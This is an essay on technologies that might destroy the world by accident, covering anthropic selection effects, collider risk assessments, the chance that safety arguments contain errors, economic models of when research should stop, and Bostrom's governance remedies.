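A discussion below *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* shows how much the evidence from survival depends on the group an observer is assumed to be randomly drawn from. Suppose 100 planets each go through a cold war, and each surviving planet has as many people afterwards as before. If the danger is high, 99 planets are destroyed, and if it is low, 10 are. A random person from all of history has about a 1 per cent chance of living after the cold war in the dangerous case, and a 47 per cent chance in the safer one, so being alive afterwards is strong evidence that the danger was low. But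 if the group includes only people who live after the war, the chance is 100 per cent in both cases, and survival is no evidence about the danger.

The critics have the better case. The narrow group seems to have little to recommend it except that it produces the shadow, and the roulette player who relies on the same reasoning will probably die. Thomas admits that his analysis depends on the disputed principle that people should normally match their confidence to the known chances, without adjusting for how many observers each outcome would produce.

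If the critics are right, Laplace's rule needs no special correction for black balls that kill everyone. But survival is evidence only about dangers that people have faced. Thomas discusses a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which used the roughly 200,000 years of our species' existence to estimate the natural risk of extinction. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. Synthetic biology and particle colliders have existed for less than a century, so the same history is almost no evidence about their risks.

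### Disasters that leave survivors

Most people would survive a disaster that only just met Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation. In the model used by Ćirković and colleagues, the bias disappears when humanity is certain to survive. A cautious person might still count such a disaster as a 15 per cent chance that they would not be here to ask the question. That makes *Q* 0.85, so the true risk would be at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, times the historical estimate. This correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many inventions to count.

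So even people who accept the anthropic shadow can treat the absence of survivable type-0 disasters as evidence about how likely such disasters are, and it may also be indirect evidence about worse ones. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that scientists could reduce the bias in estimates of giant asteroid impacts by extrapolating from smaller ones, though they say it is unclear where to start. Similarly, if new organisms or chemicals often caused disasters that killed everyone, we would expect some that killed only a tenth of the population. This reasoning does not apply to vacuum decay, which has no milder version.

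### What the Earth's age shows

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence free of the selection effect. For black holes and strangelets, they used objects whose destruction would not have prevented our existence. If a planet in the solar system had collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, astronomers would know from its gravitational effect on the other planets. No planet has done so in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers also see many stars that are more than 10 billion years old, and stars would capture dangerous particles more easily than planets.

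This does not work for vacuum decay, because nobody could see a bubble of new vacuum destroy another planet before the bubble reached Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Habitable planets had already been forming for billions of years by then. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would have lasted long enough to produce a planet as late as ours, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. If the average time between disasters is τ, the chance that a region survives for a time *t* is

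*e*^(−*t*/τ)

With a τ of one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as to last 9.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the chance of surviving to each date by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed then. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that time reduces every planet's chance of survival by the same factor.

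They ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. They concluded that such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years. The astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the limit on vacuum decay should be even stronger, because a bubble could start anywhere in the region from which light has had time to reach us, and that region grows with time.

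Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the formation date is informative only about disasters that also prevent planets from forming. Asteroids can destroy only planets that already exist. If they strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is just as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that forms early, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the risk from asteroids. The same is true of most of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom discuss, but not of vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not its planets had formed. The evidence from old planets and stars still applies to black holes and strangelets.

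If Thomas is right about survival, there is a simpler way to reach the result. The universe around us has lasted 13.7 billion years, which would be unlikely if vacuum decay were frequent. From this, he rules out a τ below about 4.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, a stronger limit than the one from the Earth's formation date. People who disagree about the anthropic shadow can therefore still agree that natural vacuum decay is extremely rare.

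To get from natural disasters to collider accidents, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the cosmic-ray argument. They assumed that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, which gave an annual risk from colliders of no more than

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁻¹²

This covers vacuum decay, black holes and strangelets, but only if natural collisions are equivalent to those in the machines. Kent notes that under sufficiently cautious assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues' analysis supports a factor of only 10 instead of 1,000. The limit would then be 10⁻¹⁰, even if the estimate for natural disasters is correct.

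Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with certain technologies, such as engineered microorganisms. It also does not apply to disasters that do not permanently sterilize a planet. The limit therefore does not cover most possible type-0 vulnerabilities.

### Random and directed search

Nielsen sees some merit but also a serious weakness in the argument that a substance like ice-nine cannot exist because it would already have formed by chance and frozen the oceans. The number of ways to arrange water molecules grows exponentially with the number of molecules, and natural processes produce these arrangements at random, so only a minute fraction have occurred on Earth, even over billions of years. Someone who understood water well could search only the promising arrangements.

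Proteins show how large the difference can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids. If each of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms had tested a trillion new chains per second since the planet formed, they would have tested about 10⁷⁹, or one in 10⁵¹ of the total. A biochemist who wants a protein with a particular shape does not have to try chains at random.

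Nielsen argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding, which directs the search, rather than from chance, though he does not predict that anyone will find a real ice-nine. Type-0 technologies would also usually come from better understanding, but their inventors would be looking for something useful and would not know that it was dangerous.

Nature's record is much better evidence about particle collisions than about designed objects. A collision has only a few important features, mainly the kinds of particles and their energy, and cosmic rays have repeated the relevant combinations a vast number of times. But a designed object can have thousands of features that all have to be right at once.

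Many proposed dangers fall between these extremes. Polywater's critics had a good argument because water and quartz had long been in contact in nature, and the laboratory method did little more than repeat that contact. The same argument would fail for mirror bacteria, which evolution could not have reached in small steps. Their absence from nature is evidence that they are hard to make by chance, but almost no evidence about whether they would spread.

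### The absence of visible aliens

Other civilizations might provide evidence about devastating technologies that humanity has not yet discovered. The galaxy has billions of stars, but astronomers have found no sign that anyone has colonized it. Some obstacle, often called the Great Filter, may stop nearly all planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space.

In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom considers whether that obstacle could be a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations discover and whose discovery leads "almost universally to existential disaster" (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi*, 2008). A type-0 vulnerability is a natural candidate, because even peaceful and well coordinated civilizations could fall victim to it.

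A type-0 technology could explain why we see no alien civilizations only if it were far more reliably deadly than Bostrom's definition requires. If a million civilizations had arisen in the galaxy and the technology destroyed 99.9 per cent of them, 1,000 would remain, and a single one might be enough to colonize the galaxy. The damage would also have to be permanent, because a civilization that lost 15 per cent of its people could recover and start exploring space a few centuries later.

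Every civilization would also have to make the discovery before it spread to other stars, and almost all would have to miss the danger until it was too late, however careful they were. The hazard could not depend on local conditions, like the sand on Nielsen's magnesium planet, so it would probably have to come from physics that is the same everywhere. It could hardly be vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum would spread beyond the civilization that made it. If many civilizations had caused one, we would probably not be here.

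Life may rarely begin or rarely become intelligent. These explanations are less worrying because they would mean humanity has already passed the hardest step. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote in 1978 that it was "quite premature" to conclude that advanced civilizations are few because they are only beginning to appear or because they all destroy themselves.

The absence of visible aliens is therefore weak evidence for a universal black ball, but it would be stronger evidence if scientists found that life starts easily. For this reason, Bostrom hopes the search for life on Mars finds nothing. If life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common in the galaxy, and whatever stops life from producing visible civilizations would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

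## Judging a small calculated risk of total loss

When an experiment has never been done and nothing like it has happened in nature, the people in charge have to rely on a calculation of the risk. Suppose they commission a safety report that puts the chance of destroying the world at one in a billion. They still have to decide how far to trust that number and whether the experiment is worth the risk.

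### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a small calculated risk of catastrophe is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument behind the calculation is sound, rather than the overall probability.

Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so the two probabilities add up:

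P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The report supplies only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if there is one. Then

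P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. About 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining the calculation to one in a trillion, or even proving that disaster is impossible, would hardly change the total.

Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both unknown terms in their example, which gives one in a million. They point out that the correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. It might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent, a negligible change. It also nearly always raises a tiny estimate, because a risk calculated at one in a billion could really be far higher but only slightly lower.

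Physicists never published the odds of a black hole disaster at the LHC, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put them below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody could be that sure of the physics behind the estimate, so nearly all the remaining risk lies in the chance that the physics is wrong.

### How often scientific arguments fail

A safety argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies matter, and correct arithmetic. The chance that the whole argument is sound is roughly

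P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Theories, models and calculations have all failed in practice. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out heating by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The Castle Bravo designers had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

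To estimate how common errors are, Ord and colleagues collected evidence from several fields:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they gave.
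- About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
- Biologists believed for more than 30 years that human cells have 48 chromosomes. They have 46.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Dar and colleagues' supernova argument about strangelets has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

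None of this evidence measures how often a carefully reviewed safety argument in physics is wrong. Many of the errors were also minor ones, such as rounding mistakes, which rarely overturn a conclusion. The closest example Ord and colleagues offer is the safety case for RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, which overlooked an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. But if Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, the oversight mattered much less than it seemed.

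People can estimate some very small probabilities well. Lottery operators, for example, can check their figures against millions of tickets. No comparable data exist for checking the figures in a safety report on a new experiment. One in 1,000 is therefore only a guess at the chance of a serious flaw, but anyone who wanted to use a much lower figure would have to justify it.

### Disaster given a flaw

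The hardest term to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. A flaw removes a reason for thinking the experiment safe, but it does not make the experiment dangerous. Similarly, if an accountant makes a mistake in proving that a company is solvent, the company is probably still solvent.

One way to get a rough figure is to multiply two probabilities. Suppose one serious flaw in ten would overturn the report's conclusion, and that without that conclusion the experiment would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly. The product is the 1 in 10,000 used above. The second probability is what a well-informed person would have believed without the report, and it varies a great deal between cases. It would be small for strangelets, because several unlikely things would all have to be true, and much larger for mirror bacteria, because the biology gives positive reasons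 to expect harm.

Ord and colleagues show how much this term matters for the LHC. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume it was that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle the question.

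Their figures were only illustrations, and nobody can measure the chance of disaster given a flaw. If we put that chance at 1 in 10,000, the LHC passes this test by a factor of 15, but if we put it at 5 per cent, the LHC fails by a factor of 33.

Leaving the term out for that reason is a mistake, because it amounts to setting the term at zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, similarly notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. Rough expert judgments are unavoidable when someone has to make a choice and doing nothing is one of the options.

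The formula also applies to the argument for using it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the estimate would then be an average of one in a billion and one in a million, weighted nine to one, which is still about one in ten million.

### Adding independent arguments

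A second argument for safety can help a great deal if it does not depend on the first. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed in only one case in a million. Model error then adds just 10⁻¹⁰ to the original estimate of 10⁻⁹.

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's study of black holes for using a sequence of arguments. The study argues from evaporation, then electric charge, then old white dwarfs, and each later argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

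But arguments that look separate may share an assumption. If both arguments in the example relied on a theory with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, that alone would add about 10⁻⁸, making the total about 11 times the original figure instead of 1.1 times. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* warned of this problem at RHIC. The astronomical limits on strangelets depended partly on theory, so if the theory were wrong, the limits might be too. Having a second team repeat a calculation catches arithmetic errors, but it is less likely to catch errors in the theory, because both teams probably learned the same physics.

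### How the collider reviewers set the limit

Even a perfectly reliable estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Kent complained that almost nobody had examined this question seriously before RHIC began operating. The physicists who calculated upper limits on the risk also judged whether those limits were low enough, without an agreed standard.

He multiplied the limits by the number of people alive, which was then about 6 billion:

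expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × population

The main limit from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit from the Moon's survival, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. (Kent's 2026 essay gives about 100,000, because it uses a limit of 2 in 100,000 that he had corrected in 2015.)

Kent then asked whether RHIC would have gone ahead if it were certain to kill 120 people. He thought it clearly would not, and guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths. Risk analysts normally treat a gamble with many lives as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, so a risk at the limit, with 120 expected deaths, should have been unacceptable too. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

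In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed that good physicists had found the weaker limits reassuring because they confused the question of whether RHIC was almost certain to destroy the Earth with the question of whether it had a small chance of doing so. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about *e*^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would have been only one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been *e*^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

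Jaffe and colleagues removed their reassuring remarks about these limits after Kent criticized them, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the original version.

Kent's figures are upper limits, so they do not mean that RHIC was expected to kill 120 people, and he agreed that the true risk was probably zero. They show that the astronomical limits were not enough by themselves to establish safety, although some physicists had claimed they were. Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the theory of quarks, which Kent deliberately left out of his calculation.

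He also compared the limits with standards used or proposed elsewhere. British guidelines for nuclear waste sites called for operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm from accidents that might kill about five people until it was below one in a million per year. Scaling this up to 6 billion deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. To count future people, he supposed that Earth could hold 10 billion people at any time for another billion years, with each person living a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year.

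| Standard | Highest acceptable risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit for the first nuclear test | 3 × 10⁻⁶, once |
| No greater than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid | about 10⁻⁹ per year |
| Less than one expected death | about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total |
| British nuclear waste guidelines, scaled up | about 10⁻¹⁵ per year |
| The same guidelines, counting future lives | about 10⁻²² per year |

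Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven supported the "asteroid test" in the second row. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one. Everyone alive today will die within about 120 years, but nobody would excuse an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year on the grounds that natural deaths far outnumber them.

The two strictest standards are very hard to reconcile with the model-error formula. If an experiment's safety case had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the experiment could meet the 10⁻¹⁵ standard only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below one in a trillion. Hardly anyone could defend that figure for a process they were worried enough to study. Kent rejected the claim that strict standards would make progress impossible, and thought more research could have considerably lowered the calculated limits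 on RHIC's risk. But lowering a calculated limit does not reduce the total risk much when most of that risk comes from possible errors in the safety case.

### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, people can exploit this by telling wild stories. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to kill a trillion people. You are almost certain he is lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name enough victims to make handing over the wallet look like the better bet. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging".

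Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can completely rule this out, but there is no plausible way for it to happen. Holding on to the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

This answer works only if nobody has described a mechanism. Physicists had described how a strangelet might grow, but nobody had described how leaving the collider switched off might destroy the Earth. However, mechanisms are easy to propose. Donahoe proposed one for polywater, a substance that turned out not to exist.

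In his 2026 essay, Kent thinks weak safety arguments would meet more resistance now than in 2000, but he does not want every new hypothesis about risk to paralyze people. He says that before people rely on an estimate of expected lives lost, they should at least have a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact. They should also look for other hypotheses with equal or larger expected effects.

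The last check matters because people can use the same arithmetic to argue for research as well as against it. Kent argues that physics beyond quantum theory might transform computing and AI, and that it would be better for people to discover it before AI takes over research. He writes that the stakes would justify funding the work even if his probabilities were 1,000 times too high, unless Pascal's mugging is a reason to discount those stakes heavily. Someone could just as easily imagine an unlikely disaster that the same discovery would cause.

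The risks in the worked example are small enough for the mugging objection to apply. A one in ten million chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths, which seems worth preventing. But that figure rests on two guesses, and changing either one tenfold would change the figure tenfold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the objection has little force against warnings about AI, because the probabilities people claim in those warnings are far from tiny.

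### When a rational planner stops

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) weighs the benefits of going ahead against the danger, using what he calls a "Russian roulette" model of economic growth. Bostrom cites the version published in 2016 on how a rational planner would balance growth against safety.

In the model, each generation lives for one period and inherits enough knowledge to provide a level of consumption *c*. It can stop doing research and keep *c*. If it continues, research raises consumption by a fraction *g* with probability 1 − π, and kills everyone with probability π. Economists write *u*(*c*) for the utility, or well-being, that people get from consuming *c*, and Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Research is worthwhile if

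(1 − π) × *u*(*c*(1 + *g*)) > *u*(*c*)

The answer depends on how quickly people get less out of each additional bit of consumption. Jones describes this with a number γ:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where *ū* is a constant that makes life worth living. If γ is 2, and *c* = 1 is the level at which life is barely worth living, this becomes

*u*(*c*) = 1 − 1/*c*

Suppose research would raise consumption by 50 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The utilities at two levels of wealth are as follows.

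| Consumption | Utility if research stops | Expected utility if research continues | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.924 | Continue |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.983 | Stop |

People with a consumption level below 34 are poor enough for a 50 per cent increase to be worth a 1 per cent chance of death. Above that level, they would be risking a very good life for a small improvement, because they already have most of what consumption can give them.

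Making research ten times safer moves the turning point to 334. But a society that starts at 10 and grows by half each generation would still stop after nine generations of research, instead of four.

If γ is below 1, the planner may never stop research. With γ = 0.5 and *ū* = 0, utility grows without limit, as the square root of consumption. The planner would then accept up to about an 18 per cent risk of extinction in every generation, although civilization would have only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting ten generations at that rate. When γ is 1, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, and research still stops eventually.

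Jones finds that studies of asset prices and of people's decisions about work mostly suggest a γ above 1. Two studies found that the value people put on their lives rises about twice as fast as income, which implies a γ of about 2, but a review of many studies found that this value rises more slowly than income. In a later paper on AI, Jones shows that a planner with a γ of 1 would accept about a one in three chance of extinction for a roughly fifty-fold rise in consumption, while one with a γ of 2 or more would be far more cautious.

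Jones admits that the roulette model leaves out research that saves lives. In a richer model, scientists can work on either consumption or safety. If γ is high enough, the planner moves more and more of them into safety, and consumption might grow by 1 per cent a year instead of 4, but it never stops growing. In that model, however, new ideas do not create danger. When each new idea carries its own chance of disaster, as with black balls, Jones expects growth would have to end even if people could also invent life-saving technologies.

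The roulette model also gives a dollar value for the risk in the worked example. Suppose everyone on Earth spends $20,000 a year, life would be barely worth living at $400, and γ is 2. To justify a one in ten million chance of killing everyone, an experiment would have to make each person about 10 cents a year better off, or about $800 million a year worldwide. At the report's original figure of one in a billion, about $8 million a year would be enough. A collider's benefits might well fall between these two amounts, in which case the decision would depend on whether anyone had allowed for model error.

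These prices are probably too low, because Jones's planner cares only about the generation now alive.

### Exploring without knowing the odds

Jones's model assumes that the planner knows the chance of disaster and that it is the same for every new idea. Real decision-makers don't know how many black balls there are or where they are. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader suggested treating the search for technology as an "explore or exploit" problem.

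A diner who always goes to her favorite restaurant is exploiting what she knows. If she tries a new place instead, she is exploring, and risks a bad meal for the chance to find somewhere better to eat for years. Exploring more is worthwhile when there is plenty of time left to use what one learns.

Choosing technologies differs from choosing restaurants because one bad choice could end all later choices. A longer future makes a good discovery more valuable but also means there is more to lose, so it no longer clearly favors exploring. The reader concluded that nobody can work out the best strategy without knowing how the dangers are distributed.

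In this framing, unlike in Jones's simple model, a planner can choose where to explore as well as how much. Some areas of research may be much safer than others. Another reader pointed out that a discovery can also change the colors of the balls still in the urn. A century of medical progress, for example, has made some possible pandemics less dangerous, so a society that stopped all research might leave itself more exposed to pandemics it had already made possible.

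Exploration is a limited way to learn about the danger of type-0 vulnerabilities. Explorers usually get warnings from small failures, but with a hidden risk like the magnesium sand on Nielsen's planet, every experiment before the fatal one may look safe.

### The cost of holding back

People who oppose caution can point out that stopping also harms people. Bostrom himself thinks a complete halt to technological development would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could.

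He also describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", which holds that the world is already losing a great deal of value while it waits. People are dying of old age, and others are suffering in ways that better technology could prevent. Natural disasters might also destroy civilization before it could stop them. If these losses are large enough, they could outweigh the danger from new inventions.

This is why Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. The surgery comparison is a much better fit for technologies that might cure aging than for a particle collider.

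A technology could offset its own risk by reducing another, such as the risk from asteroids. If asteroids have a one in a billion chance of wiping out humanity each year, a discovery that let people deflect them a century earlier would remove a total risk of about one in ten million, just enough to cancel out the risk in the worked example. But the discovery would have to help with asteroids in particular, and RHIC offered no such benefit.

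The choice is often between going ahead now and studying the danger first. Suppose a technology would make every future year 1 per cent better but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilization, and ten more years of study would halve that chance. Waiting gives up ten years of the 1 per cent improvement, worth a tenth of a year of life. It also lowers the chance of ending civilization by 1 in 2,000, which is worth more than a tenth of a year if civilization would otherwise last over 200 years. Someone who cares about distant generations should therefore wait, but someone who cares only about people with 40 years left to live should not, because for them the extra safety is worth a fiftieth of a year.

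### The type-0 actor's mistake

The people who set off a type-0 catastrophe would also have weighed the risks and benefits, perhaps carefully, but underestimated the risks. They might have believed the chance of disaster was one in a billion when disaster was almost certain.

Allowing for model error would raise their estimate to one in ten million, and they would probably still go ahead. This would not be foolish, because from what they know, their experiment looks just like millions of harmless ones. If the estimate is right, a society would have to give up about ten million such experiments to avoid one catastrophe. Under Kent's strictest standards, giving them up would be worthwhile, but Jones's planner would allow each experiment that made people better off by more than about 10 cents a year.

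The formula is more useful when the chance of disaster given a flaw is high. If that chance were 10 per cent instead of 1 in 10,000, the total risk in the worked example would be 1 in 10,000, and few people would accept that for an ordinary experiment.

It also can be used only when there is a safety argument to correct. For decades nobody had made one about chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, because nobody had thought to ask whether the chemicals could damage it.

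## What could prevent a type-0 catastrophe

A safety estimate can prevent a catastrophe only if someone thinks to ask for one and someone has the power to act on it. Bostrom's two main remedies for a vulnerable world would supply that power. States could stop virtually anyone from committing a serious crime, and some form of global governance would reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states. Neither remedy obviously helps if everyone involved wrongly believes that an experiment is safe.

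### A gap in the governance remedy

The problem appears when one reads several of Bostrom's claims together. He makes claims 1 to 3 himself. The rest, including the conclusion, is an analysis of his text.

1. If technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. The world can leave that condition through much better preventive policing, much better global governance or a change in people's motives.
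3. In a type-0 vulnerability, the key actors would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, because they misjudge the danger.
4. Better policing would not stop them, because they are doing something legal that hardly anyone opposes. Better governance would not stop them, because they have no dispute to settle. Better motives would not stop them, because they already mean well.
5. Leaving the semi-anarchic default condition would therefore not, by itself, prevent a type-0 catastrophe.

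The hypothesis describes what happens if the world stays as it is and does not promise safety if it changes, so this is not a contradiction. But Bostrom also writes that the strength of his argument for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This seems to overstate the argument's strength. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the urn contains a black ball, and that in a quarter of those cases all the black balls are type-0. The argument for his remedies should then rest only on the remaining 15 per cent.

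Bostrom says that policing and governance together would be "sufficient to stabilize most vulnerabilities", and type-0 could be among the exceptions. However, he adds in the same sentence that this would make it safe to continue scientific and technological development, which follows only if type-0 vulnerabilities are very rare. He seems to think they are, since he calls the risk of accidental devastation from a new invention usually negligible, but better policing and governance would do nothing to reduce that risk.

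A global authority could require a stricter review of any experiment that creates unprecedented conditions, pay for the review and make every country wait for the result. Bostrom includes regulating the deployment of "potential black-ball technologies" among the powers he has in mind. His test for type-0 holds the actors' beliefs fixed, but a real authority could change those beliefs by ordering more research. If ten more years of study would expose a fatal mistake, the authority could prevent the catastrophe by imposing a ten-year wait.

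Most of the protection would come from the study, though. An authority that enforced every decision perfectly but relied on ordinary reviews would approve the fatal experiment. Governance can therefore help against type-0 vulnerabilities only if it comes with a better way of finding mistakes, which would have to be developed separately.

Bostrom admits that either of his remedies could conceivably make the world more vulnerable. In a footnote, he leaves open whether leaders with strong powers of surveillance would make decisions that increase type-0 vulnerabilities or reduce them. But elsewhere in the paper he says that people who think everything they say is on the record might become more guarded and keep to approved opinions. This is a concern because a hidden danger may come to light only if someone is willing to raise an embarrassing doubt.

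He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. With separate countries, scientists in one can publish a flaw that officials in another would rather ignore. Having many governments is no protection in itself, though, because one mistaken government could still destroy the world.

### Caution and the rush that follows

Bostrom calls greater caution a "weak and limited strategy", but he says it could help against type-0 vulnerabilities if the pivotal actor were more careful and an "onrush of incautious actors" did not follow.

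Bostrom says that risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. Suppose a laboratory spends an extra year on checks, finds that its experiment could cause a catastrophe, and quietly cancels it. If twenty other laboratories will have the same equipment within five years, the first laboratory has only delayed the disaster unless it persuades them not to run the experiment.

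The rush can happen even if no one is reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

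Suppose ten laboratories each examine a dangerous experiment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

With fifty laboratories, it is over 99 per cent. The group's safety depends on its most mistaken member. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

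Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give more weight to the group's judgment and less to their own. If the ten laboratories agreed to act only when a majority thought the experiment safe, the chance of disaster would fall from 65 per cent to about 1 in 7,000.

This improvement depends on the laboratories making different mistakes. In the purest type-0 case, they would all rely on the same flawed theory and vote ten to nothing in favor. Conformity is therefore useless when everyone has missed the danger, though it is very useful once most people have noticed it. Mirror bacteria are now closer to the latter case, since many experts accept the warning but no binding global ban exists.

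Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. For type-0 risks, it seems wise to distinguish acting from objecting. Running an experiment against most colleagues' advice exposes everyone to the danger, while publishing a doubt against their advice usually does not. A rule that discouraged both would silence the people most likely to catch a shared mistake.

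Raising an objection can occasionally do harm. Bostrom notes that assessing a risk can increase it by spreading dangerous information. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, for example, people could learn from a warning about sparks how to ignite the planet.

Bostrom also doubts that people should be more cautious in general. He would rather encourage caution specifically where the worst outcome is extreme and global. But he thinks appeals for voluntary restraint may have little effect on people who gain from taking the risk, and that stronger global governance may then be needed. Such governance is more useful after someone has noticed a danger than before, because an international authority may be no better than anyone else at discovering that an experiment is deadly, but it could stop other laboratories from running it.

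### Clues before the draw

If nobody could predict a ball's color, nobody could know which experiments deserved extra caution. Bostrom therefore modifies his urn so that the balls have different textures that correlate with color, and a person can get some idea of a ball's color by feeling it before pulling it out. He also imagines strings or elastic bands connecting some of the balls, so that pulling on one brings others with it. For example, research on ordinary synthetic cells makes mirror cells easier to build.

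He does not describe a dangerous texture, but he worries most about technologies that disturb nature in a new way or create unprecedented conditions. Mirror bacteria and chlorofluorocarbons suggest two more warning signs, the ability to spread unaided and the tendency to last for decades once released.

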